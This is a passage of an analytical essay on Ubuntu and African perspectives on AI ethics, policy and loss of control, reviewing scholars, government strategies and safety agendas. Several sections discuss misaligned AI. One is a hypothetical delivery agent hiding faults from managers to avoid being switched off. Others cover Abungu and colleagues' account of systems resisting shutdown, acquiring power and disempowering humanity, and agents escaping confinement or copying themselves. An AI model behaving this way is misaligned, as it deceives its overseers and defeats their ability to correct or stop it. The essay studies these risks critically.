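Nyamnjoh also gives examples of writers who do better, some of whom use relational ideas to rethink consent and privacy. He also praises Mensah and van Wynsberghe's work on "sustainable AI", which both applies and criticises Ubuntu. They argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. They point to mines and electronic waste sites in the AI supply chain, which often displace or harm women who farm and care for others. An official who took this seriously would count losses that a carbon audit leaves out, such as the hours a woman spends walking to a clean well after a mine pollutes the nearest one.

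Mensah and van Wynsberghe also discuss *ethical dumping*, the practice of putting the dirty or risky parts of an industry where regulation is weak. They treat it as a breach of solidarity between regions and generations, and as damage to a spiritual order that includes ancestors and the natural world, whereas critics usually treat it as a failure of consent or compliance. Nyamnjoh thinks their view changes the moral analysis but says little about procedures.

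Ubuntu could still change a decision. Suppose a company wants to ship old servers to a country that has no law on electronic waste and whose government has agreed to take them. A lawyer checking compliance might approve the shipment. Someone who thinks the company owes solidarity to the people living near the dump would tell it to pay for safe recycling or keep the servers. This conclusion doesn't depend on Ubuntu's spiritual claims, and a utilitarian who counted the harm to people's health might agree with it, but it does require more of the company than getting everyone's formal agreement.

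### Ubuntu in African AI policy

In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Kinfe Yilma (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, looks for Ubuntu in several continental documents and in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only ones available in English when he wrote. He finds nothing resembling Ubuntu in four of the five national strategies. He treats Benin's as a partial exception because it asks designers to consider people, the planet, prosperity, peace and solidarity, among other things, though it never mentions Ubuntu. Even this seems generous, since people, planet, prosperity and peace are also headings in the preamble to the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which is a likelier source.

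The African Union's continental strategy, which its Executive Council adopted in July 2024, calls for ethics guidelines that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma observes that people can respect a value simply by not damaging it, so the drafters of the guidelines need not build anything on Ubuntu. But the passage contradicts his conclusion that, apart from Benin's strategy, no national or continental initiative refers to Ubuntu or implies it. It would be more accurate to conclude that the African Union mentioned Ubuntu without requiring anyone to apply it.

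Yilma finds the same problem in other official texts. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" side by side, as though they were separate values. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has a passage about interconnected societies. One of the recommendation's drafters says the passage was meant to include Ubuntu along with Buddhism and Taoism, so it can't be very specific about any of them.

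Yilma's sample is small and leaves out South Africa. Ubuntu's absence from Egypt's policy is weak evidence, because few people would expect to find Ubuntu in Egypt. Its absence from Rwanda's is stronger evidence, since scholars describe Ubuntu as prominent in Rwandan communities. So is its absence from a 2021 continental blueprint by the organisation Smart Africa, because South Africa led the drafting. Yilma concludes that neither Ubuntu in its present form nor these policies offer a "clear, coherent and practicable framework". He still wants scholars and policymakers to define African ethical principles and work out how they apply to AI.

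South Africa's government soon made an attempt of its own. As Schutters (2026), in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa’s AI governance landscape?*, reports, the draft national AI policy of April 2026 adopted ubuntu as a "lens" and required AI to serve the common good as well as individual privacy. It also contained some unusual measures:

- a state-backed fund to compensate people harmed by AI when nobody can trace the harm to one developer
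- equitable wages for local gig workers employed by multinationals, and psychological care for people who label data
- an option for consumers to deal with a human being instead of an AI system, "where feasible"

The option to reach a human is the most relational of these measures, though an office that has already cut its staff could say that offering it isn't feasible. Schutters connects the labour measures with a "Data Justice" approach, not with ubuntu, and compares the compensation fund to South Africa's existing Road Accident Fund. Ubuntu may have encouraged the drafters to include all these measures, but a government unfamiliar with ubuntu could have adopted the same list.

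The draft lasted 16 days. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes these to AI hallucination. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy. Because of the withdrawal, South Africa never tested the ubuntu lens on a real system, but this is not evidence against ubuntu.

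### Has ubuntu had its day?

Some African philosophers think that no amount of drafting would help. In "The end of ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that ubuntu belonged to a traditional way of life that industrialisation and modernity have displaced, and that political elites now promote it for their own purposes. Thaddeus Metz replied in "Just the Beginning for Ubuntu" (2014) that a politician's misuse of ubuntu does not refute it as an ethical theory, and that scholars have only begun to work out what it implies for modern societies.

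Yilma agrees with the critics about the facts. He cites xenophobic attacks on African migrants in South Africa, and research finding that ubuntu played no significant part in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's work, despite Tutu's appeals to it. This is good evidence against the romantic view that South Africans already live by ubuntu, but much weaker evidence about how they should live, because people can break a sound moral rule. City dwellers have also built communal institutions that owe little to village life. In the talk that Khosa reports, Primus mentions burial societies and *stokvels*, clubs whose members pool their savings. Anyone studying how a payment app affects a community could ask the members of these clubs.

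The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. As Yilma points out, a developer can't tell from the Ubuntu proverb how to design anything. Courts have spent decades deciding what "dignity" requires in particular cases, and engineers have proposed precise, if conflicting, measures of "fairness". Ubuntu has much less of this work behind it in AI, even if, as defenders may reply, the other two terms are no clearer on paper.

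It would help if reviewers said whose version of Ubuntu they were using, so that developers could see why two reviewers might disagree about a system. Metz's principle leads to fairly definite questions, such as whether people cooperate voluntarily and whether anyone helps them for their own sake. A reviewer relying on Menkiti would pay more attention to whether people can still carry out their obligations.

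Critics also fear that Ubuntu will pressure people to conform, and the African Union's wording makes this fear more reasonable. A government could use the phrase "collective community over individuality" against a journalist or a gay couple. Gyekye leaves room for dissent and Metz requires cooperation to be voluntary, so neither would accept the phrase as a summary of his view. Mensah and van Wynsberghe's feminist criticism also shows that people can use African ethics to revise Ubuntu. The African Union could remove part of the danger by deleting the phrase.

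### Trust as a software procedure

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) tries to supply the missing procedure. It objects to frameworks, such as the European Union's, that treat trust as something developers can build into a system and auditors can certify. It describes trust instead as a moral relationship between the people who make a system and those who depend on it, in which each side accepts some vulnerability. It derives four principles from earlier literature and assigns them to the ordinary stages of software development, from deciding what a system is for to monitoring it in use.

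Their principle of *communitarianism* requires a system to benefit the whole community, especially its marginalised members. *Respect for others* protects everyone's dignity, whatever their capacity to reason. *Integrity* requires developers to be honest and do what is right even when no law compels them. *Design publicity* requires developers to explain from the outset what a system is for, how it works and why they designed it that way.

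Amugongo and colleagues emphasise Ubuntu, but their sources are mixed. Their idea of trust as a two-way obligation comes largely from Cornelius Ewuoso's work on African ethics and medical AI, and their principle of respect uses Metz's account of moral status. They take design publicity from work on algorithmic transparency by Loi and others, and add community involvement to it. They also draw on the feminist ethics of care.

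In their main example, a team builds a tool that advises doctors on prescribing antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists help define its purpose before anyone collects data. They also help decide which records the team may use, and patients can refuse further use of their data without penalty. Together they choose measures of success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. Testers look for wrong recommendations, ways someone could use the tool to coerce patients, and ways it might neglect some of them. Once the tool is in use, doctors can see how often it fails, and the team can restore an earlier version if an update makes it worse. If bad advice hurts a patient, the team must admit it, investigate and try to repair the relationship.

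A developer could follow most of these steps. But many of them are standard participatory design, and the studies the paper cites for the benefits of designing systems with users come from human-computer interaction research. The procedure also gives nobody in the workshop the job of speaking for the wider community, which is a surprising omission for a communitarian approach. For example, needless prescriptions help bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, which harms patients in other towns and in later years. The workshop may discuss resistance, but if everyone present prefers quick prescriptions, the team could follow the procedure and still build a tool that harms those patients.

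Ubuntu affects the outcome more in their other example, an AI tutor for schools. Amugongo and colleagues hold that developers must not aim to replace teachers, because education is a shared process of growth and pupils need their teachers' empathy. This rule would exclude a tutor designed to replace teachers before anyone had compared exam results, whereas an ordinary test of fairness or accuracy would not. The rule may be too strict for a school that has had no mathematics teacher for two years, though a developer could reasonably answer that the tutor isn't replacing anyone there.

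They did not test the procedure. Both of their examples are hypothetical, and they describe their work as a theoretical model without measures for evaluating trust. Asking people whether they trusted the tool would not be a sufficient test, because friendly workshops might make doctors trust bad software. Researchers could have one team develop a prescribing tool through the workshops and another develop one in the usual way, then assign the tools to similar clinics at random. They could insert a few wrong recommendations in simulated cases and see which doctors noticed. If the relational procedure works, doctors' trust in the tool should more closely match its reliability.

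### A suspended grant

The difference Ubuntu makes is easier to see in a single decision. Primus, summarising a United Nations Development Programme report, warns that opaque systems may deny people benefits and erode trust, particularly among women, rural populations and marginalised groups. Suppose a welfare agency pays a monthly grant to people who earn less than 4,000 rand, and its software checks mobile-money accounts and automatically stops the grant when someone's income seems too high.

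Nomvula earns 2,000 rand a month from sewing. She is also treasurer of a burial society whose 30 members each send 100 rand to her phone every month. The software adds this 3,000 rand to her earnings, calculates an income of 5,000 rand and stops her grant. Staff on the agency's helpline can tell her only that the system has found undeclared income.

A human-rights reviewer and an Ubuntu reviewer would both tell the agency to stop doing this. The human-rights reviewer would say that Nomvula has a right to social security and to a fair procedure before she loses it. The Ubuntu reviewer would say that the agency has damaged her standing in the community, because she cannot answer for herself to anyone able to listen. Both would ask for advance notice, an explanation, and an official who can overrule the software. On these points, the Ubuntu review adds little except another reason to comply.

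Suppose the agency agrees. It now warns Nomvula 30 days before stopping a payment, and an official clears her after looking at the society's account book. She never misses a payment, but she has to make two trips to town and may have to make them again next year. So she resigns as treasurer. Most other members also receive grants and refuse the job for the same reason, and after a few months the society closes.

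The human-rights reviewer may find nothing wrong, since everyone has received the right payment and a fair hearing. She could appeal to freedom of association, but she would have to argue that an inconvenience amounts to interference. The Ubuntu reviewer would object at once, because the agency has made it costly for neighbours to help each other. He would require the agency to stop counting money held for others as income, and to ask burial societies how their money moves before it changes the rule. Some claimants might then hide earnings by calling them society funds, so the agency would have to check a sample of account books. That seems a reasonable burden for keeping the societies open.

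The reviewers might also differ about the remedy. Suppose Nomvula's neighbours had heard that she was under investigation and suspected her of stealing from the society. Paying her the missing grant would not restore their trust. The Ubuntu reviewer would want an official to tell the members, with her permission, that she had done nothing wrong. Human-rights courts can order apologies too, so the reviewers would differ mostly in emphasis here.

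The Ubuntu reviewer and the human-rights reviewer could disagree if the agency offered to replace the software with a village committee that vouched for claimants. An Ubuntu reviewer might welcome this, since the committee would know what the 3,000 rand was for. The human-rights reviewer would point out that its members would also learn who was claiming a disability grant because of HIV, and could turn away a woman they disliked. An Ubuntu reviewer who followed the African Union's formula might not share these concerns, but one who followed Metz should, because the committee would have power over people who had never chosen to confide in it.

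The agency could instead leave the decision with an official and let claimants bring a neighbour to speak for them. Nomvula could bring the society's secretary, and the man with HIV could come alone.

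## What African writers and institutions say about loss of control

The agency that stopped Nomvula's grant still controlled its software and could have changed it at any time. Writers on Ubuntu have said much less about AI systems that escape human control than about scoring models and chatbots. Two who do discuss loss of control respond to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning machine learning pioneer who has warned since 2023 that AI might take control away from people. One thinks the warning rests on a mistaken view of reality, while the other repeats it and asks for better safeguards. Other African researchers approach the subject through human rights, national sovereignty or the weakness of state institutions.

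### Kassa's answer to Hinton

Augustin Kassa, who works in Villanova University's theology department, starts *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology* (2025) from an interview Hinton gave CNN in May 2023. Hinton said he wanted to blow the whistle on the danger of machines "getting control over us", and admitted that he had no solution. Even so, he had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on large AI experiments, because he thought Chinese developers would carry on if American ones stopped. Kassa agrees that nobody can halt AI, because he thinks people and technology have depended on each other since someone first made a tool out of a sharp stone.

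Kassa thinks Hinton is wrong to picture AI as an object separate from people. He blames this on a *fragmented* view of reality, which divides humans from machines and individuals from the collective. He proposes that people instead see technology as part of a single whole with God, humanity and the universe, a view he calls *technicity* and draws from two African sources.

One is ancient Egyptian cosmology, in which the creator god Atum brings forth the twins Shu, or life, and Tefnut, or order (*ma'at*). Ma'at governs the movements of the cosmos, limits what the gods create and guides human conduct. Kassa argues that it also governed Egyptian technology. For example, Egyptians regarded writing as sacred and expected people to use it with the same truthfulness and moderation as in the rest of life.

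His other source is Ubuntu, which he treats as a theory of the universe in which a vital force, *ntu*, runs through everything. The Rwandan philosopher Alexis Kagame divided what exists into human beings (*muntu*), things (*kintu*), place and time (*hantu*) and manner of existing (*kuntu*). He described a kintu as a being without intelligence, such as a bow, hen, tree or stone. Kassa argues that AI is a kintu that has become intelligent and now evolves along its own path. He says that because AI shares ntu with people, it can know, as they do, that they all belong together. He concludes that nobody has reason to fear that AI will destroy humanity. He adds that halting any one of the four categories, even for a moment, would damage the unity that sustains them all.

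Despite their many disagreements, Menkiti, Gyekye and Metz are all concerned with how people become persons or ought to treat one another, but Kassa's argument depends on a claim about what the universe is made of. Someone could accept Metz's secular principle and reject everything Kassa says about ntu.

### Does interdependence keep AI safe?

Two things can depend on each other and still do each other great harm. Kassa praises the Egyptians for harnessing the Nile's annual flood, on which their whole civilisation depended. But a flood that was too high could wash away villages, and one that was too low could cause famine. The Egyptians dug channels and kept a calendar because they depended on the river, but that dependence did not make its floods less dangerous.

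Interdependence sometimes restrains people. A shopkeeper and her supplier treat each other decently partly because either could take their business elsewhere. People might restrain AI developers in a similar way, by withholding electricity, computer chips or permission to build. But Kassa objects to even a brief halt, which rules this out. On his view, people would keep depending on AI without using the leverage that makes mutual dependence safe. The dependence could also become one-sided, because AI systems need people to run power stations and chip factories only as long as machines can't do it.

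An intelligent machine that knows what people know might behave no better than they have. On Kassa's own account, human beings belong to the whole and can understand that they do, yet they have exploited each other and the natural world for much of their history.

Kassa also makes two concessions that count against his conclusion. Early in the article, he denies that technology is a neutral tool and says that technological systems often develop an "autonomous momentum" that can override people's intentions, which he recognises as one of Hinton's concerns. Later he says that if AI systems learn to use others as instruments, they will be copying how people already behave. So on his view, developers now see the world in a fragmented way, and their systems take on that outlook and can also override their intentions. This is a good argument for fearing AI now. He promises that technology will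 sustain life *within a properly integrated vision* of the cosmos, which he thinks modern societies lack. A reader who accepted all of this might reasonably support a pause until societies acquire that vision.

Kassa answers that pauses are dangerous too. He quotes Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who write in *The Coming Wave* that societies that stagnate technologically tend to become unstable and collapse. Their claim is about societies that stop innovating altogether. A temporary halt to the largest AI experiments would not take away tractors, hospital scanners or even existing chatbots.

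Kassa's Egyptian source supports regulation better than his Ubuntu source does. In the creation story he quotes, even the lord of the universe lays the foundation of things by ma'at, and Kassa explains that the god creates freely but within limits that protect the whole. The same reasoning seems to support limits on AI companies. Kassa presents ma'at and ntu as two expressions of the same vision, but he uses ntu to oppose the restraint that ma'at supports.

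### The same tradition, with brakes

Thami Msubo, who wrote a book on AI ethics, reached a different conclusion in a column for South Africa's Sunday Times in January 2026. He lists Hinton's warnings about job losses, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and machines that surpass human intelligence. He also repeats the warning that a system which believes people are blocking its goals may learn to mislead them to survive. Msubo wants developers to build in safety from the start, as engineers build brakes into a Formula One car, and he offers Ubuntu as a "moral operating system" for AI.

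Msubo says that AI is not wrong in itself and that the real danger lies with people who misuse it. But the deception Hinton warns about could happen without misuse. Suppose a delivery company tells an AI agent to keep parcels on time, and the managers switch the agent off for a day whenever they hear of a fault. The agent might learn to hide faults, although the managers are honest and their goal is harmless. Msubo explains the danger better elsewhere in the column, when he says that AI becomes very good at optimising whatever people prioritise. This covers honest mistakes in setting a goal as well as deliberate abuse.

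Ubuntu has a smaller role in the column than the phrase "moral operating system" suggests. Msubo uses it to ask who gets left behind when speed becomes the only value. That question is useful when he discusses software that screens job applicants and can't recognise what they have lived through, but it doesn't help an engineer discover whether the delivery agent is hiding faults. Msubo also explains how machines learn by correcting their errors, which he compares to a footballer practising free kicks. He points out that people combine such feedback with conscience, culture and community, and that machines will not unless designers make them. This describes the alignment problem quite well, but designers still have to work out how to make machines do this.

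Kassa and Msubo therefore draw opposite lessons about restraint from the same tradition, although Msubo doesn't call for a pause either and says Ubuntu steadies progress without slowing it. They disagree about where a machine's good behaviour would come from. Kassa thinks AI already shares in a unity that tends towards the good of all, while Msubo thinks machines have only the values people give them through data, incentives and rewards. The proverb about persons doesn't settle this disagreement, because it describes how human beings become persons, not how machines acquire goals.

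### Whose control?

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that runs several African AI projects, has published an essay that questions the idea of human control. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence, which would match human experts on a range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would exceed the best human abilities in almost every field. Like Mhlambi, it argues that AI developers adopted a narrow, rationalist idea of intelligence, though it does not rely on Ubuntu. In Zambia, for example, people count social responsibility as part of intelligence, so a machine that reasoned better than anyone but felt no responsibility for others would not count as very intelligent.

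In its essay, the Global Center on AI Governance argues mainly from history. After the Second World War, US president Harry Truman described much of the world as underdeveloped and prescribed more science and technology. Later programmes to bring computing to poor countries still assumed that Africa lacked knowledge and that outsiders could supply it. The Center presents superintelligence as a speculative continuation of this thinking. Africans would again do the tedious and harmful jobs, as child miners in Congo and data labellers in Kenya already do, while others benefited. The Center also objects that even people who work on responsible AI insist on human control without properly asking which humans' priorities they mean, or whether these should override the rest of nature.

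The question matters because experts usually define loss of control as a system being outside *anyone's* control. Suppose a Californian company's AI agent runs Kenya's mobile-money network, and Kenyan regulators can neither inspect it nor switch it off. By the usual definition, the agent is under control because the company can do both, even though Kenyans have no control to lose. If the company then lost control, Kenyans would be worse off, since nobody could stop the agent. But if the company regained control, the regulators would still have none. Power asymmetry and loss of control are therefore separate problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved.

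The essay is less convincing when it says that general intelligence and superintelligence exist mainly in imagination and discourse. Following the journalist Karen Hao, it argues that companies can raise money by promising "intelligence" because nobody agrees on what the word means. Companies do have this incentive, and superintelligence remains a prediction if it must surpass the best humans even in wisdom and social skills.

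However, people could lose control of a much more limited system. Researchers can test for the abilities that would make this possible, such as evading shutdown, without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. An agent that escapes the computer its operators confined it to is outside their control at that moment, even if it could not comfort a bereaved neighbour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* did not assess the systems of 2025 as capable of causing a full loss-of-control scenario, but it found these abilities improving, which gives little support for dismissing the danger as imaginary in late 2026.

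The Zambian idea of intelligence helps to describe the danger. Hinton fears a machine that is very good at achieving its goals but has no sense of responsibility towards people. Calling it unintelligent because it lacks that sense would not make it easier to stop.

### An African agenda for AI safety

Samuel Segun bases human dignity on the capacity to commune in his earlier paper on African values, but the long study he led, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argues mostly from human rights and sovereignty. In it, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) define AI safety broadly enough to include existential risks, and they distinguish immediate risks from remote and potentially catastrophic ones. They then follow the 2025 edition of the international safety report and sort the risks to Africa into malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks such as job losses and electronic waste.

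The words "loss of control" appear in a heading about military AI, which the paper classes as malicious use. The paragraphs below it cover the lack of rules for autonomous weapons, drones that might kill civilians by accident, and armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons when they attack army bases in countries such as Nigeria and Mali. In that last case, an army loses control of its weapons to other people. A system that escaped everyone's control would fit better under malfunction, but there Segun and his co-authors discuss only reliability and bias. They cite Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of language models as possible "insider threats", only to support a remark about unreliable models in science and education.

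They propose a five-point plan:

- base AI policy on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to harm
- establish an African AI Safety Institute
- teach the public about AI and its risks
- build an early-warning system for AI-generated fakes and manipulation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years

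The institute would probably do the most to address loss of control, because its staff would evaluate the most advanced models. They would need a great deal of computing power to do this, and Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The forum could help by negotiating with foreign developers on behalf of the continent. The early-warning system would be of little use, because software built to detect deepfakes on social media wouldn't detect an agent copying itself to another server.

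Segun and colleagues also report that only 11 of 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8%) showed any activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability". Kenya alone had all three kinds of evidence the index looked for: government frameworks, government actions and work by others. These figures don't measure concern about loss of control, since a country could qualify with a rule about accuracy. The index also covers activity only up to November 2023.

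At a webinar on the agenda in September 2025, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI described a more dangerous experiment, in which he had prompted an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*. He warned that if people waited for someone to misuse such a tool, they might not get the chance to act. Such an attack could be catastrophic, but it would not involve loss of control, because the agent would be doing what its user asked. Scott Timcke, one of Segun's co-authors, replied that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". He is right that a safety institute could protect rich countries and neglect poor ones, but distributing AI's benefits fairly would not protect anyone from a poison, so safety and justice cannot replace each other.

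Later initiatives do not mention loss of control, but their scope could include it. In November 2025 the Global Center and the University of Cape Town launched a research hub on AI safety, peace and security. According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), the hub's researchers understand safety as the technical work of making systems reliable and avoiding new harms, and security as defence against malicious attacks. A study of AI agents that resist shutdown would fall under this definition of safety.

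The African Observatory on Responsible AI, in a submission to the United Nations, takes four groups of risks from the African Union's continental strategy:

- environmental risks, such as the water that data centres use
- system-level risks to democracy and equality
- structural risks, among which it counts cyberattacks, bias and job losses
- risks to African values, such as the displacement of indigenous knowledge

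None of them is loss of control. The Observatory asks governments to agree on red lines grounded in human rights. It gives the governance of AI agents as an example of a pressing issue on which people should be able to request further talks. It also says that African value systems that promote dignity and good relations with the natural world should guide AI governance, but does not say what they would require of an agent.

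### Why the Global South might worry about extinction

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI might escape human control and what would follow. Cecil Abungu, one of the two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program and is a research affiliate of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He later contributed to Segun's agenda. The paper defines "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little or no human help. In 2024, Abungu and his colleagues expected such systems within five to ten years.

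They describe six risks. The first five depend on weaknesses that many countries in the Global South share. Automation could destroy the advantage of cheap labour, and AI weapons could make frequent armed conflicts deadlier. Where courts are weak, governments could use AI to watch and silence their opponents. People with high trust in technology and less schooling may be easier to manipulate, and systems trained mostly on Western data could displace local cultures.

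The sixth risk is mass death from *misalignment*, where a system pursues goals that conflict with human values. Developers find it very hard to write down everything people care about, so they train a system with an imperfect measure of success. Human evaluators also make mistakes, and may reward behaviour that only looks good. Researchers have seen small examples of this, such as a program that wins a game by exploiting a glitch. A much more capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. In the worst case, it might disempower humanity to prevent interference, or change the Earth's environment to make its computers run faster, and everyone could die.

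The risk of authoritarianism and the risk of misalignment depend on opposite assumptions about control. Abungu and colleagues suggest that dictators may prefer machines to soldiers because a machine is less likely to disobey a cruel order. They acknowledge that this holds only if the dictator can control the machine, whereas in the sixth case nobody can. Both dangers could be real, for different systems or at different times, but reducing one may increase the other. Making AI perfectly obedient to its operator would prevent it from escaping control, but it would also give a dictator a police force that obeys every order. A government worried about both dangers would need to limit what operators may order as well as what machines may do.

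The sixth risk also depends much less on where people live, since extinction would affect London and Lilongwe alike. Abungu and his co-authors still think the injustice would be greater in the Global South, because countries elsewhere develop the technology and get most of the benefit. They add that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions, citing pages Isaac Schapera published in 1955 on communities in southern Africa. This single sentence and its footnote are the closest they come to a relational argument, and they directly connect an African tradition with the end of humanity.

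The paper argues for acting now because a poorer country could do little later. People can use a virtual private network to get round a national ban on an online AI system, and the data centres that run the system may lie outside the government's jurisdiction. The paper therefore recommends that governments appoint study groups on highly capable AI, write its risks into policy and form coalitions to press companies and Western states. It doesn't identify anything a coalition could withhold if the companies refused to listen. Countries that export cobalt might threaten to restrict sales, for instance, but they would lose income, and the threat would be weak unless most exporters joined in.

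### What governments have said

African governments do not yet seem to have taken up this advice. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union. They also studied the African Union's AI strategy and national AI strategies or policy frameworks. Their introduction refers to twelve countries' strategies, but their method section and results cover thirteen.

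They read each document in full and classified it by hand because they considered the collection too small and varied for statistical text analysis. They rated the strategies for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and institutional detail. They sorted speakers into *Development Champions*, who mainly promote growth, *Governance Advocates*, who stress ethics and regulation, and *Strategic Balancers*, who do some of both.

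All thirteen national strategies rated "high" for their emphasis on development. For safety, two rated high (Morocco's and Nigeria's), four medium to high, one medium and six low. Of the ten states whose public statements were studied, four were classed as Development Champions, three as Strategic Balancers and three as Governance Advocates. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high for safety, but its public statements rated low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that his country's slumber worries him more than AI.

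The safety ratings are little use as evidence about loss of control, because they combine very different concerns. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish *proximate* safety, which covers near-term harms such as disinformation and bias, from *structural* safety, which covers the concentration of power, the erosion of democratic oversight and advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare. They find that governments concentrate on proximate safety and that structural concerns are largely absent. But their tables have a single column for safety, so readers can't see how many documents mention structural risks, let alone loss of control.

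Their conclusion that governments give structural risks "seemingly" no attention also goes too far. They report that Kenya's strategy discusses the power of technology platforms and data colonialism, which are surely matters of concentrated power. The evidence better supports their more cautious statement that these issues receive little attention. They also don't report whether both of them rated every document separately. Comparing separate ratings would have shown how much the ratings depended on the reader.

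Iluobe and Selvan consider whether governments neglect AI safety because they are poor. The businessman Tony Elumelu, for example, has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present, and that longer-term risks such as dependence on foreign technology are building up now, so governments can't treat AI safety as a luxury for later. This is a good reply for present harms but a weaker one for loss of control, which a ministry in Nouakchott might sensibly expect to have little influence over. They answer that rules and infrastructure are hard to change once established, so countries that stay out of the discussion now will have fewer choices later. That may justify sending a few people to international talks, but it doesn't show how much of its health or electricity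 budget a government should give up for them.

Governments outside Africa may well say just as little about loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance, and they did not rate strategies from other continents. Finding the same pattern in countries such as Portugal and Peru would suggest that it is normal for states that don't build frontier AI, rather than a specifically African attitude.

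### Silence, rejection and a small sample

| Source | Grounds | Main concern | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassa | Ubuntu and Egyptian cosmology | Fragmented view of reality | Sees no reason for fear and opposes a pause |
| Sunday Times column | Ubuntu | Work, dignity and fairness | Repeats Hinton's warning and wants safety built in |
| Global Center on AI Governance essay | Critique of development | Power asymmetry | Doubts superintelligence and asks whose control |
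| Segun and colleagues | Human rights and sovereignty | Present harm and power asymmetry | Uses the term for weapons and armed groups |
| African Observatory on Responsible AI | Human rights | Present harm and power asymmetry | Does not mention it |
| Abungu and colleagues | Vulnerabilities of the Global South | Future misuse and inequality | Explains it as one risk of six |
| Iluobe and Selvan | Lock-in and influence over global rules | Governments' neglect of safety | Includes it among structural risks |

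Most of this material concerns present harm and power asymmetry. Only Abungu and his co-authors explain step by step how a system might escape control and cause a catastrophe, and they do not use Ubuntu in that explanation. Of the two texts based on Ubuntu, one denies that the danger is a reason for fear, and the other is mostly about more familiar problems.

Kassa is also the only writer here who clearly rejects the fear of AI destroying humanity. The essay on superintelligence comes fairly close, since it treats such systems as largely imaginary, but someone could accept its criticism of the companies and still want them to test their agents. The African Union's list of risks and most of the government statements don't mention the danger. Officials may consider it unreal, think other countries should deal with it, or never have been asked about it. Such omissions can be misleading. Segun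 and colleagues don't mention runaway systems under malfunction, yet they define AI safety to include existential risk and want an African institute to test the most advanced models.

The sources are also less independent of one another than they may appear in the table. The Global Center published the essay on superintelligence, employs several of the main contributors to Segun's agenda, hosted the webinar, helped found the hub in Cape Town and runs the Observatory. Its chief executive, Rachel Adams, was a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy. If a few people there had taken more interest in loss of control, much of the record would be different.

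All these texts are in English, and Iluobe and Selvan left out some official material because of language and translation problems. The African Observatory on Responsible AI mentions guidelines for French-speaking Africa that six West African countries helped develop. There may also be relevant work in Arabic, Portuguese, Swahili or isiZulu, and other Ubuntu-based discussions of AI catastrophe in English. A few scholars, officials and campaigners cannot represent the opinions of well over a billion people.

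The little evidence about public opinion concerns trust in AI rather than loss of control. Abungu and colleagues cite an international survey in which people in South Africa, Brazil, China and India trusted AI more than people in the Global North did. A woman in Durban might say in such a survey that she trusts the app that checks her symptoms, and still be horrified by an AI agent that its makers could not switch off. To find out, researchers would have to describe that agent to her in her own language and ask what she thought its makers owed her.

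## Which catastrophes a relational account can condemn

Neither Kassa nor Msubo works out what the makers of an uncontrollable AI agent would owe to the people it endangers. Metz's theory suggests an answer, because his principle requires people to respect the capacity for communal relationship, which a large enough catastrophe would destroy in everyone.

### From relational harm to catastrophe

The argument has four steps:

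1. It is a grave wrong to destroy someone's capacity for communal relationship. Metz's principle implies this. Nyamudo (2026), in *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, quotes him as calling communal relationality our "distinctive and higher nature", which people must avoid degrading.
2. Some AI catastrophes would destroy this capacity in everyone, or leave people with no way to use it. This is a prediction about technology, and the evidence for it has to come from AI researchers.
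3. People who knowingly cause such a catastrophe, or recklessly risk one, wrong everyone it would affect. This extends Metz's view of who is to blame for a dangerous self-driving car.
4. A relational account therefore condemns what these people do.

Neither Metz nor Nyamudo, who writes mainly about poverty and land, draws this conclusion.

The second step covers two kinds of injury. A murderer destroys his victim's capacity. A jailer who keeps a prisoner in solitary confinement for ten years may leave the prisoner's capacity intact, but gives him nobody to use it with. Metz's principle seems to condemn the jailer too, since respecting a capacity surely involves more than leaving it undamaged. AI could injure people in either way.

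The third step depends on which risks are wrong to take. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs him even if the gun doesn't fire. Every driver also puts pedestrians at some risk, but not every driver wrongs them. Metz's principle doesn't specify a level of risk that separates the two cases. A relational thinker could instead ask whether the people at risk share the benefits and have had some say in it. Most pedestrians sometimes travel by car, and they can vote for a lower speed limit. A woman in Durban has no such influence over a laboratory in California, so the laboratory would need a much better justification for exposing her to even a small risk of death.

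### Sudden extinction

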